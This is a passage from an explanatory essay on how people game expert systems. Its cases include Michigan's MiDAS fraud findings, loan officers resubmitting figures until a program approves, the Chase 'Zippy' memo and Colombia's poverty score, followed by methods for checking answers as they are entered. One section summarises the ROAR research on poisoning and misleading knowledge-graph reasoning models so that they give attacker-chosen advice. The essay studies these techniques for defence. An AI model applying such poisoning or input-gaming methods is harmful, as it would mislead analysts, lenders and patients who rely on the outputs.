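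Tajmir, Raja and colleagues (2017), from the same hospital, looked for gaming more directly in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, a trial of a program that advised on X-rays. They defined gaming as entering inaccurate data to avoid burdensome exchanges with the program. One of them compared what clinicians had told the program with their notes in 158 randomly chosen charts. The two conflicted in 1.3% of cases (about two charts) and agreed in 10.7% (about 17). In the rest, the notes were too incomplete to tell.

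The 1.3% is therefore a poor measure of how common gaming was. Among the charts that allowed a comparison, the conflict rate was about one in ten, but that is based on only two conflicts. Other results from the trial are just as hard to interpret. Clinicians who used the program followed the X-ray guidelines more often than the others did (92.6% against 61.8% for ankles), yet they also ordered more ankle X-rays (64.3% of visits against 48.9%). They may have reported tenderness to justify X-rays they already wanted, or their patients may have had worse injuries, since serious fractures were about twice as common in their group.

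Later studies have found high agreement between required fields and doctors' notes. Oertli and colleagues found a match in 95.2% of 644 antibiotic prescriptions. Carlone and colleagues found a match in 95% of 500 orders, compared with a median of 78% in 14 earlier studies, and no sign that prescribers used the free-text box to get past the hard stop. These figures are encouraging about careless errors, but they are weaker evidence about deliberate ones than the D-dimer study is. Clinicians write the notes and fill in the field, so one who wanted to justify an unnecessary antibiotic could put the same diagnosis in both.

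A mismatch does not prove dishonesty either. *Justification* (Kalra, Bernardo and colleagues, 2024) lists other possible causes, including errors in the health record, a complicated illness and pressure from the patient. To establish intent, researchers would need evidence of what the person believed while typing. The final value does not show this, and an interview gives only the person's own account. Most staff in the Dutch hospital, for instance, denied sharing their login details, but five members of its support team said that it happened. A record of every attempt would reveal more, because it would show whether a user kept changing one answer until the program produced the desired result, as some loan officers have done.

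### Michigan's fraud questionnaire

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people who had claimed benefits had committed fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and government bodies. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), if the information conflicted on an important point, the system could flag the claim to stop payments, and it sent the claimant a questionnaire to resolve the conflict. Officials had programmed MiDAS to infer intent from the questionnaire, even when the claimant did not reply.

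Some of the conflicts arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency's MiDAS system spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and reported no income for the other seven. MiDAS would assign her $400 for each of the 13 weeks, so her truthful answer of zero would look like a lie.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc.*, an appeal court ruling in a case brought by five claimants, Judge Clay (2019) describes the questionnaire as their complaint presented it. Claimants had ten days to reply. A yes-or-no question asked whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The form then asked, "Why did you believe you were entitled to benefits?" and offered eight answers. One was that the claimant needed the money, others described honest mistakes, such as reporting pay after tax instead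 of before or assuming that the employer had reported it, and the last was "other".

The second question is worded as if something was wrong with the claim. A person who had received the correct benefits could choose only "other", and the agency did not state on the form what it suspected, so she could not know what to explain. According to the complaint, choosing any of the listed reasons led to a finding of deliberate fraud, even though several describe a misunderstanding.

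In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a later ruling made after the two sides had exchanged evidence, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit gave a narrower account. Certain answers, or failure to return the form, led to a fraud finding, but claimants could also add a statement and evidence of their own. Besides repaying the benefits, a claimant could owe a penalty of up to four times the amount.

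A missing reply was therefore enough for a finding of fraud. The form warned that without a reply, the agency would decide on the "available information". In a 2021 ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that this warning gave people almost no notice that silence would count as fraud. State officials argued that the claimants had said the forms did not confuse them. The judge answered that the claimants had understood the words, but not why the agency suspected them. He also cited a 2016 report in which Michigan's Auditor General said that the agency needed to give such claimants the facts and reasons behind its suspicions.

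Failing to answer a questionnaire is poor evidence of what a person intended. One claimant, Kristen Mendyk, said she had probably never received the questionnaires because she had moved. Someone opened another claimant's online account 22 times in the year between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding, but the claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, could not remember whether she had read the form. Neither woman had replied, and MiDAS classified both as having committed fraud deliberately. The appeal court ruled in 2023 that the two remaining officials were immune from the claims, without deciding whether the forms were constitutional.

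The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

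That is roughly 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 93%, but that figure came from an early review of only some of the cases.

According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS applied heavy penalties, which are reasonable for deliberate fraud, to people who had made mistakes. In other cases, the wage figures were at fault. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases that staff had also handled, says that averaged quarterly wages were involved in 72% of the reversals up to that point.

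The agency did not say how many of the reversed findings resulted from a missing reply. It stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and left fraud findings to trained staff. Human review probably helps, but the 44% reversal rate suggests it isn't enough when the investigator starts from an averaged wage and a questionnaire that doesn't tell the claimant what to explain.

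## How people find the answers that give the result they want

To steer an expert system on purpose, a person needs some knowledge of its rules or a way to test answers against them. She also needs at least one fact that affects the result and that nobody will check. A loan applicant with a copy of the six-rule credit table could choose her answers without testing any. An applicant who had never seen the table could work it out by running six consultations, one for each path through the questions. Neither could steer the result if the lender looked up every answer itself.

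People can look up some of the rules, because governments publish the criteria for taxes and benefits so that people can plan around them and appeal against mistakes. HMRC, for example, has a manual on employment status. People who use a system every day also learn which answers it accepts and can coach others. Users can learn from the system's own explanations too, a feature that was one of MYCIN's main attractions.

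### Explanations that reveal the rules

MYCIN's designers thought that doctors would be more likely to accept its advice if they could see the reasons for it. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues set out to give users access to as much of the program's knowledge as possible. In their sample session, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and the program displays a version of RULE037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule adds evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. When the user types WHY again, the program displays RULE003, which uses the family to identify the organism. Before answering, the user therefore knows which conclusion "no" would support, how strongly, and how MYCIN would use that conclusion.

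The command HOW traces an established fact back to its source. If a user asks how MYCIN established that the organism is Gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. If she asks how it established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites RULE027. She can therefore tell which conclusions came directly from her answers and which came from the rules. For a conclusion with several sources, MYCIN lists the running total of certainty after each rule. In one example, RULE003 raises the certainty of *E. coli* from 0.55 to 0.74.

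Users could also ask about the rules without reference to any patient. MYCIN answered the question "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" by listing ten rules and offering to print any of them. One is RULE006, which treats an organism as a probable contaminant if it is one of three named bacteria and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. A user who wanted MYCIN to disregard an organism could learn from that rule what to enter.

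MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by reporting what stopped the relevant rules from applying. This is the most useful explanation for someone who wants a different result, because it identifies a condition that failed, though there may be others. The unemployed man in the credit example had to change two answers to get a low risk rating through R1, so an explanation that mentioned only his lack of a job would have left out the other answer.

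Scott and colleagues do not describe any doctor using these explanations to manipulate the program, and it is hard to see why one would. MYCIN only gave advice, so a doctor who preferred another drug could prescribe it. The same explanations would be riskier in a program that approves loans or blocks orders for scans, because the user cannot get the loan or scan unless the program approves it.

### Changing an answer and running the case again

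MYCIN's CHANGE command was meant for correcting mistakes, but it also let users run experiments. Shortliffe explains that the program kept everything the user typed in a separate table from its conclusions. After a change, MYCIN erased its conclusions but reused the user's other answers, so it asked only for the new answer and any facts the new path required. The purpose was to save doctors from typing everything twice. But because the other answers stayed the same, any difference in the advice had to come from the changed one, so users could test whether an answer was decisive.

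The designers planned to keep a library of old cases and run them through new versions of the rules to catch unwanted side effects. A user who reruns one case with different answers learns about the rules by the same method.

When the answer is a number, a user can search for the cut-off. Suppose that a lender approves applicants above some monthly income, that the cut-off lies between $3,000 and $11,000, and that nothing else about the application changes. Raising the income by $500 at a time could take 16 attempts. It is faster to try $7,000, see which half of the range contains the cut-off, and then try the middle of that half. Each attempt halves the range, so after *n* attempts its width is 8,000/2ⁿ dollars. Four attempts narrow it to $500 and seven to about $63. Knowing the cut-off more precisely lets the user exaggerate the income by less, which is less likely to look odd to anyone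 who reads the file later.

This kind of search works only if the system gives its result immediately and lets people try again without consequences. HMRC's anonymous tool nearly meets both conditions.

### 442,255 attempts at a European bank

The most detailed evidence that people do this comes from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), which uses the records of 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank left the decision to a program. A loan officer typed in the applicant's details, and the program combined them with an outside credit score and any history at the bank to produce a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off. The officer could not overrule a rejection, but she could change the details and ask for a new rating.

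The officers had good reason to try. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their fixed salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week. They were unlikely to be caught, because the bank checked documents such as salary certificates only for a random sample of loans, after approval. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. A separate risk-management system stored every attempt, but officers generally didn't know that, and the bank had rarely used it.

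This system recorded 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application, and one application had 69. On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the European economy. This let the researchers see whether the officers' behaviour changed with the cut-off. The table shows the average number of attempts for applications near the two cut-offs.

| Rating on first attempt | Average attempts when the cut-off was 14 | Average attempts when the cut-off was 11 |
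|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

Under the old cut-off, the number of attempts jumped between applications first rated 14, the worst rating that passed, and those first rated 15. Under the new cut-off, the jump was between 11 and 12. Officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts than before on applications first rated 12, which used to pass and now failed. The number of attempts hardly changed for applications first rated 1 to 10. After the researchers allowed for differences between loans, customers and officers, a failed first attempt was associated with roughly 30% more attempts.

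An innocent explanation is possible. An officer whose application fails may simply look harder for typing errors. One case from 4 May 2009, for a loan of €4,000, is difficult to explain that way:

| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Program rejects |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Program rejects |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
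| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Program rejects |
| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer accepts |

The officer seems to have doubted the €10,000 figure, tried one closer to the original, and gone back to €10,000 when that failed. The whole sequence took 13 minutes. Berg and colleagues chose this case because it is so striking, so we can't tell from it how typical it was.

If officers were only correcting errors, a loan that reached a given rating after many attempts should be as safe as one that got the same rating at once. But among loans that just met the cut-off, those with more attempts defaulted more often. Among loans that passed at exactly 14 under the old cut-off, 12.15% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two. Among loans that passed at exactly 11 under the new cut-off, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%.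 For loans rated two notches better than the cut-off, the difference almost disappeared in both periods.

Across all the loans, about 1.6 more attempts (one standard deviation) were associated with 10–15% more defaults according to the paper's introduction, or 12–16% according to its detailed results. These increases are relative to the average default rate of 2.49%, so they amount to 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

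The officers mostly changed the facts that were easiest to alter. After an application first failed, the part of the rating based on income, costs, assets and debts tended to improve, while the outside credit score and the account history hardly moved. Defaults were higher when officers lowered the recorded debts and costs, which they could do by leaving something out, whereas an increase in income or assets needed a supporting document. Defaults were also higher when the attempts followed each other quickly, leaving little time to check anything with the customer.

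Manipulation explains the overall pattern much better than untidy finances do, though the evidence doesn't prove what any particular officer knew. People with untidy finances might need more corrections and also default more often, but that would not explain why the extra defaults appeared at the cut-off and moved when it moved. Only about 16% of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last attempt, and some of those changes were presumably honest.

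These figures come from the 2013 working paper. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports the same main finding from almost a quarter of a million applications. It also reports that manipulation was widespread, that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year, and that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Berg and colleagues conclude that relying on figures instead of judgement does not solve the problem unless the bank also pays the people who enter the figures in a way that does not reward distortion, or can detect it.

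Cut-offs can also attract manipulation when they only decide who looks at a case. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 76,000 mortgage applications at a European bank where riskier ones needed approval from a risk manager on a fixed salary. This review cut defaults by more than half. Loan officers could avoid it by changing their entries, but the estimated benefit was similar when Berg used the first set of entries to identify the applications that should have gone to review. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied small-business lending in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* and found that loan officers proposed inflated ratings when a second person had to approve them. The approvers expected this and reversed part of the inflation.

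### The "Zippy" memo

The officers at the European bank could work out the cut-off from their own attempts. In the American mortgage business, someone wrote the method down in a memo called "Zippy Cheats & Tricks", which the newspaper *The Oregonian* reported on in March 2008. Zippy was JPMorgan Chase's automated underwriting system, a program that decided whether a mortgage application met the bank's rules. According to PopMatters' *Beating Zippy*, the memo instructed the outside brokers who brought applications to Chase. It dealt with stated-income loans, which didn't require the usual proof of income.

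Calculated Risk (2008), in *Zippy Cheats & Tricks*, a post on a finance blog, quotes the memo's three steps:

- Enter all of the borrower's pay as base income, instead of listing bonuses, commissions and tips separately.
- Remove any mention that part of the down payment is a gift.
- If the application still fails, add $500 to the borrower's income "to see if you can get the findings you want", and exaggerate the assets in the same way.

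A Chase spokesman confirmed that the memo was e-mailed from the bank but said it did not reflect corporate policy, according to the newspaper's article as reposted on iTulip. "This is not how we do things," he said. Chase dismissed the employee who had sent it. HousingWire's *It's always the weakest link* quotes her as saying that she did not write the memo and had received it from a colleague along with training documents.

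Calculated Risk's *More On Chase and the Zippy Tricks* (2008), by a writer who had drafted lending policies herself, explains why each step might work. Lenders treat bonuses and commissions with caution because they vary from year to year, and usually want at least a two-year record of them. Entering all income as base pay avoids that scrutiny, even if the total is correct. Lenders ask about gifts because borrowers who put in none of their own money default more often, and because some frauds depend on gifts. The writer argues that in these two cases the memo was evidence that Chase had programmed sensible rules.

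She was more critical of the third step. A broker who could resubmit an application with a slightly higher income each time could find the system's cut-offs, and she thought repeated increases should have triggered a fraud warning. She also thought a program should ignore any ratio based on unverified income. Some lenders at the time offered loans for which borrowers left the income and asset boxes blank. She considered these less foolish than stated-income loans because the lender had to study the credit report and the property valuation instead. A made-up number could keep an underwriter or a program from checking the application more closely.

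The memo is weaker evidence than the European bank's records. It was unclear how widely it had circulated, and the blog's writer suspected that it had started as a joke. She also acknowledged that Zippy might have handled resubmissions better than the memo implied. The memo does show that someone in the business understood the method well enough to reduce it to three steps, and that at least one employee thought it worth sending to brokers.

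### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia, local officials learned the entire formula for a poverty score. From 1994, municipalities sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods to ask about housing, utilities, education, family and earnings. A computer program supplied by the central government turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) compares the scores from before and after officials knew how the program calculated them.

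At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify them. The number of interviews rose around mayoral elections, especially before the 1997 election. This was opportunistic, but it did not require false answers. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, the distribution of scores had no clear step at the cut-off of 47. From 1998 it had a sharp one, with many more people just below the cut-off than just above it, and the step grew over the following years.

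Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the answers of about 18 million people. Most of the recorded scores matched the recalculated ones, which showed the same step at 47. So in most places the program had correctly applied its formula to answers that must have been false, and nobody had simply typed in a lower score. In a few municipalities, though, someone seems to have overwritten the results with whole numbers or zeros that the formula could not have produced.

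The researchers then looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They flagged about 415,000 people in the places and months where such matches were most common. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31 and had the same schooling, earnings and possessions on file, as well as the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. An official who had found one set of answers that worked could reuse it for everyone.

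Identical answers are suspicious but do not prove fraud in each case, since poor families in similar houses may well resemble each other. That resemblance cannot account for 45,000 identical scores in a day. Camacho and Conover also tested other explanations for the step. Household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to lower the score, showed no step at 47, and interviewers had not shifted towards poorer neighbourhoods. The step was larger where mayoral elections were close. It also seemed smaller in areas with more newspaper readers or community organisations, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

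It is harder to say how much of the change was due to the formula. Over the same period, the public was learning that being interviewed was not enough, because the score decided who qualified. Politicians who wanted votes therefore had more reason to lower scores at about the time the formula gave them a way to do it. The two effects probably reinforced each other, and the timing of the step does not show how much each contributed.

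Families may have distorted their answers too. The researchers mention stories of people who hid their possessions, or who borrowed and lent children. Interviewers could catch some of this because they could see the house and ask for identity cards and birth certificates. These checks could not stop an official from changing the answers afterwards. The municipalities processed the interviews themselves, so the people with the most to gain from extra beneficiaries also controlled the data.

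Colombia still uses a version of the score. According to Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation, the planning department changed the formula for the fourth version and set up an exchange with 34 public and private databases to check what people report.

### Evidence planted for an honest user

An outsider can work out which answers give the result they want, then arrange the evidence so that an honest user enters those answers. Xi, Du and colleagues study this in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*. They look at programs that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a large network of facts such as "this malware launches that kind of attack". These programs use trained neural networks, rather than hand-written rules like MYCIN's, to find the entry in the graph that best fits a query. But they depend just as much on the user's description of the case.

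Suppose a security analyst asks an expert system how to deal with malware on a network that targets BusyBox, a software package, and floods other computers with traffic. The system identifies it as Mirai, a well-known example, and recommends resetting the login details. Brickerbot, another type of malware, also targets BusyBox, but resetting the login details does not stop it. Whether the advice is useful therefore depends on which symptoms the analyst includes in her query.

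An attacker can exploit this by repackaging malware so that it shows extra, misleading symptoms. The analyst sees them, includes them in her query, and gets an answer to a different problem. Xi and colleagues call this query misguiding, which leaves the stored knowledge unchanged. They distinguish it from knowledge poisoning, in which the attacker plants false facts in the sources used to build the graph, such as public threat reports.

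The researchers built a family of attacks called ROAR that uses both methods, and tested it on security, medical and general-knowledge questions. The attacker needs only partial knowledge of the graph and of the model that reads it, and does the trial and error on a substitute built for the purpose. The attacker therefore does not have to send the real system a series of suspicious queries that someone might notice in a log of attempts.

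In two of their medical tests, Xi and colleagues (2023) tried to make the system suggest a cold as the diagnosis for queries that involved a sore throat, and throat lozenges as the treatment. ROAR got medical systems to suggest a chosen treatment at a rate of over 0.97 for the queries it targeted, without affecting others. That figure is for ROAR as a whole, so it does not measure how well planted evidence would work alone. The researchers also ran the tests in a laboratory, on queries they had generated, and a real analyst might notice an out-of-place symptom.

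An attacker can still make use of an honest user. The analyst has no motive to distort anything, and what she enters may be true, because the malware really does show the symptom. A colleague who checked her query against the infected machine would find that they match.

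## Checking answers as they are entered

The European bank's program let an officer cut a customer's recorded liabilities from €23,000 to €10,000 in about a minute. Many borrowers owe €10,000, so a test of that answer alone would not have caught the change. An edit rule is a test that an answer, or a combination of answers, must pass before the system accepts it. The weakest rules check a single answer, and stronger ones compare it with the user's other answers, typical cases or outside records.

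### Types, ranges and relations

O'Leary recommended starting with tests programmers already used on databases, such as checking that a numeric field contains a number. He then suggested tests specific to the subject, and gave the example "pay rate times hours worked = total pay".

Suppose an expert system asks a worker for her hourly pay, her hours last week and her total pay for the week. A type check rejects "full time" in the box for hours. A range check rejects anything over 168, the number of hours in a week. If she enters $20, 40 hours and $8,000, all three answers pass those checks, but they don't satisfy O'Leary's formula because 20 × 40 is 800.

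The formula does not show which answer is wrong. The correct total could be $800, the correct hourly rate could be $200, or the correct hours could be 400. The range check rules out 400 hours, but the program cannot choose between the other two. The formula would also not detect that a worker had entered her hours and rate in each other's boxes, since the product would still be $800.

A worker who wants to claim $1,000 instead of $800 has to tell a second lie, for example by raising her rate to $25. That lie is as easy to type as the first, but it gives an investigator another fact to look up. The check also requires the program to ask for a total it could have calculated. A program that asks as few questions as possible may have no answers to compare, as when an applicant in the credit example claims a high income.

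Statistical offices use edit rules on a large scale. Kim, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneous Edit-Imputation for Continuous Microdata*, describe three common kinds for numbers:

- A range rule sets limits for one answer.
- A ratio rule sets limits for one answer divided by another. A firm's yearly wages per employee might have to lie between $1,000 and $1,000,000.
- A balance rule requires parts to add up to a total, such as production workers and other employees to all employees.

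Some of these rules catch impossible answers, such as more years of work experience than years of life, and others catch unlikely ones, such as a statistics professor's salary of a billion dollars. Answers often fail these checks even when nobody has much to gain. Kim and colleagues examined the records of 1,869 American makers of metalworking machinery from a 2007 census. Staff had already corrected some of the data by hand, but 585 records still had missing values or broke at least one rule.

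### Finding the answer at fault

In 1976, the statisticians Fellegi and Holt published a method for deciding which answers to change when a record breaks the rules. Greenberg (1986), in *The Use of Implied Edits and Set Covering in Automated Data Editing*, a report for the US Census Bureau, explains it with a questionnaire that has three fields:

| Field | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–14, 15 or over |
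| Marital status | Single, married, divorced, widowed, separated |
| Relation to head of household | Head, spouse, other |

Each edit rule forbids a combination of answers. Under rule 1, anyone under 15 must be single. Under rule 2, the spouse of the head of household must be married. The record to repair describes a 12-year-old widowed spouse, which breaks both rules.

Marital status appears in both rules, so it might seem enough to change that one answer. But no permitted status works. "Married" breaks Rule 1 because of the age, and the other four break Rule 2 because of the word "spouse". The method avoids this trap by working out the hidden rule first. It has four steps:

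1. Derive every rule that follows from the stated ones. Whatever marital status a spouse under 15 has, it must break Rule 1 or Rule 2. This gives Rule 3, which forbids a spouse under 15.
2. List all the rules that the record breaks. The 12-year-old widowed spouse breaks all three.
3. Find the smallest group of fields that includes at least one field from each broken rule. No field appears in all three rules, so at least two answers have to change.
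4. Choose new values for those fields that satisfy every rule.

The third step uses the same reasoning as the theorem about overturning sets, in which a successful change had to alter at least one answer in every sufficient set. Here, changing any two of the three fields can repair the record. The possible repairs are equally small but produce records of very different people. Changing age and marital status can give a married adult, changing age and relation can give a widowed head of household, and changing marital status and relation can give a single child.

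Even when there is only one smallest repair, it may be wrong. Suppose the record says "married" instead of "widowed". It now breaks Rules 1 and 3, and both involve age, so the method changes the age to 15 or over and keeps the other two answers. That is sensible if someone typed 12 instead of 72. But if the record belongs to a 12-year-old daughter whose mother entered her own marital status and relation on the wrong line, the method changes the only correct answer and keeps the two false ones, and the new record passes every rule.

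The method works best when errors are rare and independent, because a single error is then more likely than two. Lies, however, are often connected. If a user tells two lies that support each other and one truth that contradicts them, the truth will look like the error.

Kim and colleagues measured how far the smallest repair can be from the right one. They generated artificial records with nine numerical fields and put random errors in 40% of them. The faulty records had an average of 2.8 wrong fields, but the Fellegi-Holt method changed only 1.7. After its repairs, the average for one field was about three times the true average. Their own method, which also considers how the fields usually vary together, changed 3.8 fields per faulty record and brought the same field's average within 1% of its true value. In this test, changing too many fields did less harm than changing too few. However,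 their method had an advantage because its model of the data had the same form as the one that generated the records.

Many statistical offices adjust the method by weighting each field by its reliability and looking for the repair with the smallest total weight. To show why this might help, Kim and colleagues use the example of a pregnant man aged 40. Changing either his sex or his pregnancy status would fix the record, but at that age the pregnancy seems more likely to be the error. A lender could similarly give income a low weight, because applicants have a reason to exaggerate it.

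*A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* proposes counting the operations needed to repair a record instead of the fields that must change. This suits mistakes that spoil several fields at once, such as entering a mother's answers on her daughter's line.

The first step can also be too much work. In one of Greenberg's examples, five rules about six fields lead to 13 more. Winkler and Chen (2001) mention situations with more than 10³⁰ distinct patterns of rules, far too many to list in advance. An expert system with a few dozen questions may avoid this problem. Greenberg points out that the derived rules are also useful for judging the stated ones. If a derived rule forbids an answer regardless of the other answers, nobody can give that answer and pass, so the designer has to remove it from the permitted answers or correct the rules.

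A statistical office usually fills in the new value itself, often by copying it from another record that passed the checks. This is reasonable for producing totals and averages. But an expert system gives advice about one person, and a copied answer would be a guess about her. In an expert system, the method is more useful for choosing which answers to ask her about while she is still at the keyboard.

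### Comparing a patient with typical cases

A set of answers can satisfy every general rule and still be odd for a particular kind of patient. CENTAUR, a Stanford program that interpreted breathing tests, looked for such oddities. Aikins, in *A Representation Scheme Using Both Frames and Rules*, explains that it stored a prototype for each lung disease and one for healthy lungs. A prototype is a description of a typical case. For each test, it could contain:

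- the plausible values for a patient with that disease
- values that suggest a measurement error, with the likely reason and a remedy, such as repeating the test
- a default value to use if the user answers "unknown"
- a number from 0 to 5 for how much the test matters in recognising the disease

In CENTAUR, a surprise value was one that was neither plausible nor a likely error. In Aikins's sample session, a patient referred for suspected asthma has 261% of the predicted volume of air left in the lungs after breathing out. This and four other results are surprise values for the healthy-lung prototype, and they lower its score to −699 on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. The prototype for obstructive airways disease, in which air has trouble getting out of the lungs, scores 990. CENTAUR then diagnoses a severe case of the asthma type.

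CENTAUR treated the surprise values as evidence against the patient being healthy rather than as mistakes. It flagged a value as a possible error only when the value matched a known type of error or no prototype could account for it. These checks ran during the consultation, so a technician could repeat the test at once or decide whether the case was worth continuing.

This check catches results that fit no disease, but not results that fit the wrong one. If a technician entered another patient's results by mistake, CENTAUR would find a prototype that matched them and diagnose the other patient. The user's beliefs also influenced the program's expectations. In the sample session, the word "asthma" on the referral gave the asthma prototype a score of 900 before the user entered any test results. Later, CENTAUR chose asthma from three possible subtypes for the same reason. The test results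 supported that choice, but a wrong referral would have had the same initial effect.

### Is the answer wrong, or the rule?

A value may also look wrong because the prototype's range of plausible values is too narrow. CENTAUR let users widen the range, but they had to decide for themselves whether the range or the measurement was at fault.

Fu's *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty*, a paper from the late 1980s, offers a way to investigate this for rules with strengths, like MYCIN's. It starts from a case in which an expert has said the system's conclusion is wrong. Fu represents the knowledge base as a network in which every rule is a link with an adjustable strength. Each answer the user entered also has a link to the fact it is supposed to report, and weakening that link amounts to doubting the answer. A training procedure borrowed from neural networks then adjusts the links until the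 system reaches the expert's conclusion.

Fu runs the training three times. The first run may adjust only the links for answers, the second only the rules, and the third both. The pattern of successes and failures suggests where the fault lies:

| Adjusting answers only | Adjusting rules only | Adjusting both | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Either, so an expert decides |
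| Works | Fails | Works | The answers |
| Fails | Works | Works | The rules |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Both |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear, so an expert has to resolve it |

There are three other possible patterns, but Fu considers them unlikely. In all of them, adjusting both fails although a more limited adjustment works.

The doctor who types "anaerobic" for an aerobic organism gets too much support for *Bacteroides*. The system could reduce that support by giving her answer less weight or by weakening RULE036, so the outcome might well be the one in the first row of the table. Fu's method partly protects sound rules from being weakened. It keeps a set of reference cases that agree with the existing rules, and if an adjustment makes the system get any of them wrong, it adds those cases to the training. This makes it harder to weaken a rule that many other patients depend on.

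Fu tested the method on a 50-rule system for diagnosing jaundice, using 20 patient cases. A medical expert supplied false rules, and Fu added between one and ten of them in each of ten experiments. With ten false rules, the system diagnosed 60% of the cases correctly. After training removed eight of them, it diagnosed 90% correctly. The method did not delete any of the original rules in any experiment.

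Fu's method found bad rules well, but Fu planted no false answers, so the experiments do not show how well it would find those. The method also needs someone who knows that the conclusion is wrong. When an applicant lies about her income, the lender's conclusion follows correctly from what she said, and the lender may not suspect anything until she stops paying. The method could help to explain the mistake then, but it could not have caught the lie when she entered it.

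### Comparing answers with outside records

The checks described so far compare only the user's own answers, so a careful liar can make them all agree. But she usually doesn't control a bank statement or a laboratory's computer. Kim and colleagues mention two outside checks that statistical offices use, contacting people again and consulting administrative records. For its census of manufacturers, the US Census Bureau telephones some firms, particularly large ones, to verify doubtful figures, but calling every firm would cost too much. It takes data on very small firms from other federal agencies.

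An outside record can settle a disagreement only if it covers the same thing as the answer. Michigan's fraud system compared truthful weekly answers with wages it had spread over a quarter, and treated the difference as a sign of fraud. Some questions, such as whether a doctor thinks a blood clot is the most likely diagnosis, have no outside record.

Other people's answers can also serve as an outside record. In one Colombian municipality, 45,000 interviews were identical. Each could have described a real family, so an edit rule that checked one interview at a time would have had no basis for rejecting any of them. They looked suspicious only when researchers compared them with each other.

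### Blocking an entry or asking for confirmation

A hard check blocks an entry until the user changes it. A soft check asks the user to confirm the entry and accepts it if they do. The choice matters most for answers that are unusual but possible. Suppose a lender adds a check that flags applicants who report a high income and no job. It would flag a retired woman who lives on her investments. With a soft check, she could confirm that both answers are true, but with a hard check she would have to give up or invent a job. If she invented one, the check would have caused the lender to record a false answer.

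It therefore makes sense to use hard checks, which refuse an answer, only for impossible values, and soft checks, which ask the user to confirm it, for unlikely ones. A program can safely refuse 400 hours in a week, because no truthful user needs to enter it. It should only ask the user to confirm a billion-dollar salary, which is unlikely but possible.

How people respond to a hard check seems to depend on whether it lets them answer truthfully. The Dutch doctor whose pop-up required new data seems to have had no truthful option, and he said he would make the data up. The American prescribers who had to give a source of infection could choose "source unknown", and researchers found no sign that they used the free-text box to get around the requirement. But these studies covered different tasks and used different methods, and neither compared a hard check with a soft one for the same question.

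There is less evidence about soft checks, such as CENTAUR's option to widen a range, which let the user keep an odd value by declaring it plausible. Aikins does not report how often users widened the range instead of repeating the test. Someone in a hurry might well widen it, and if the program kept the wider range, it would not flag a similar value from the next patient.

Both kinds of check can help a dishonest user. If she sees a message that total pay must equal the rate times the hours, she knows how to make her false answers consistent. If the check is soft, she can also confirm the lie.

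### Lies that pass every check

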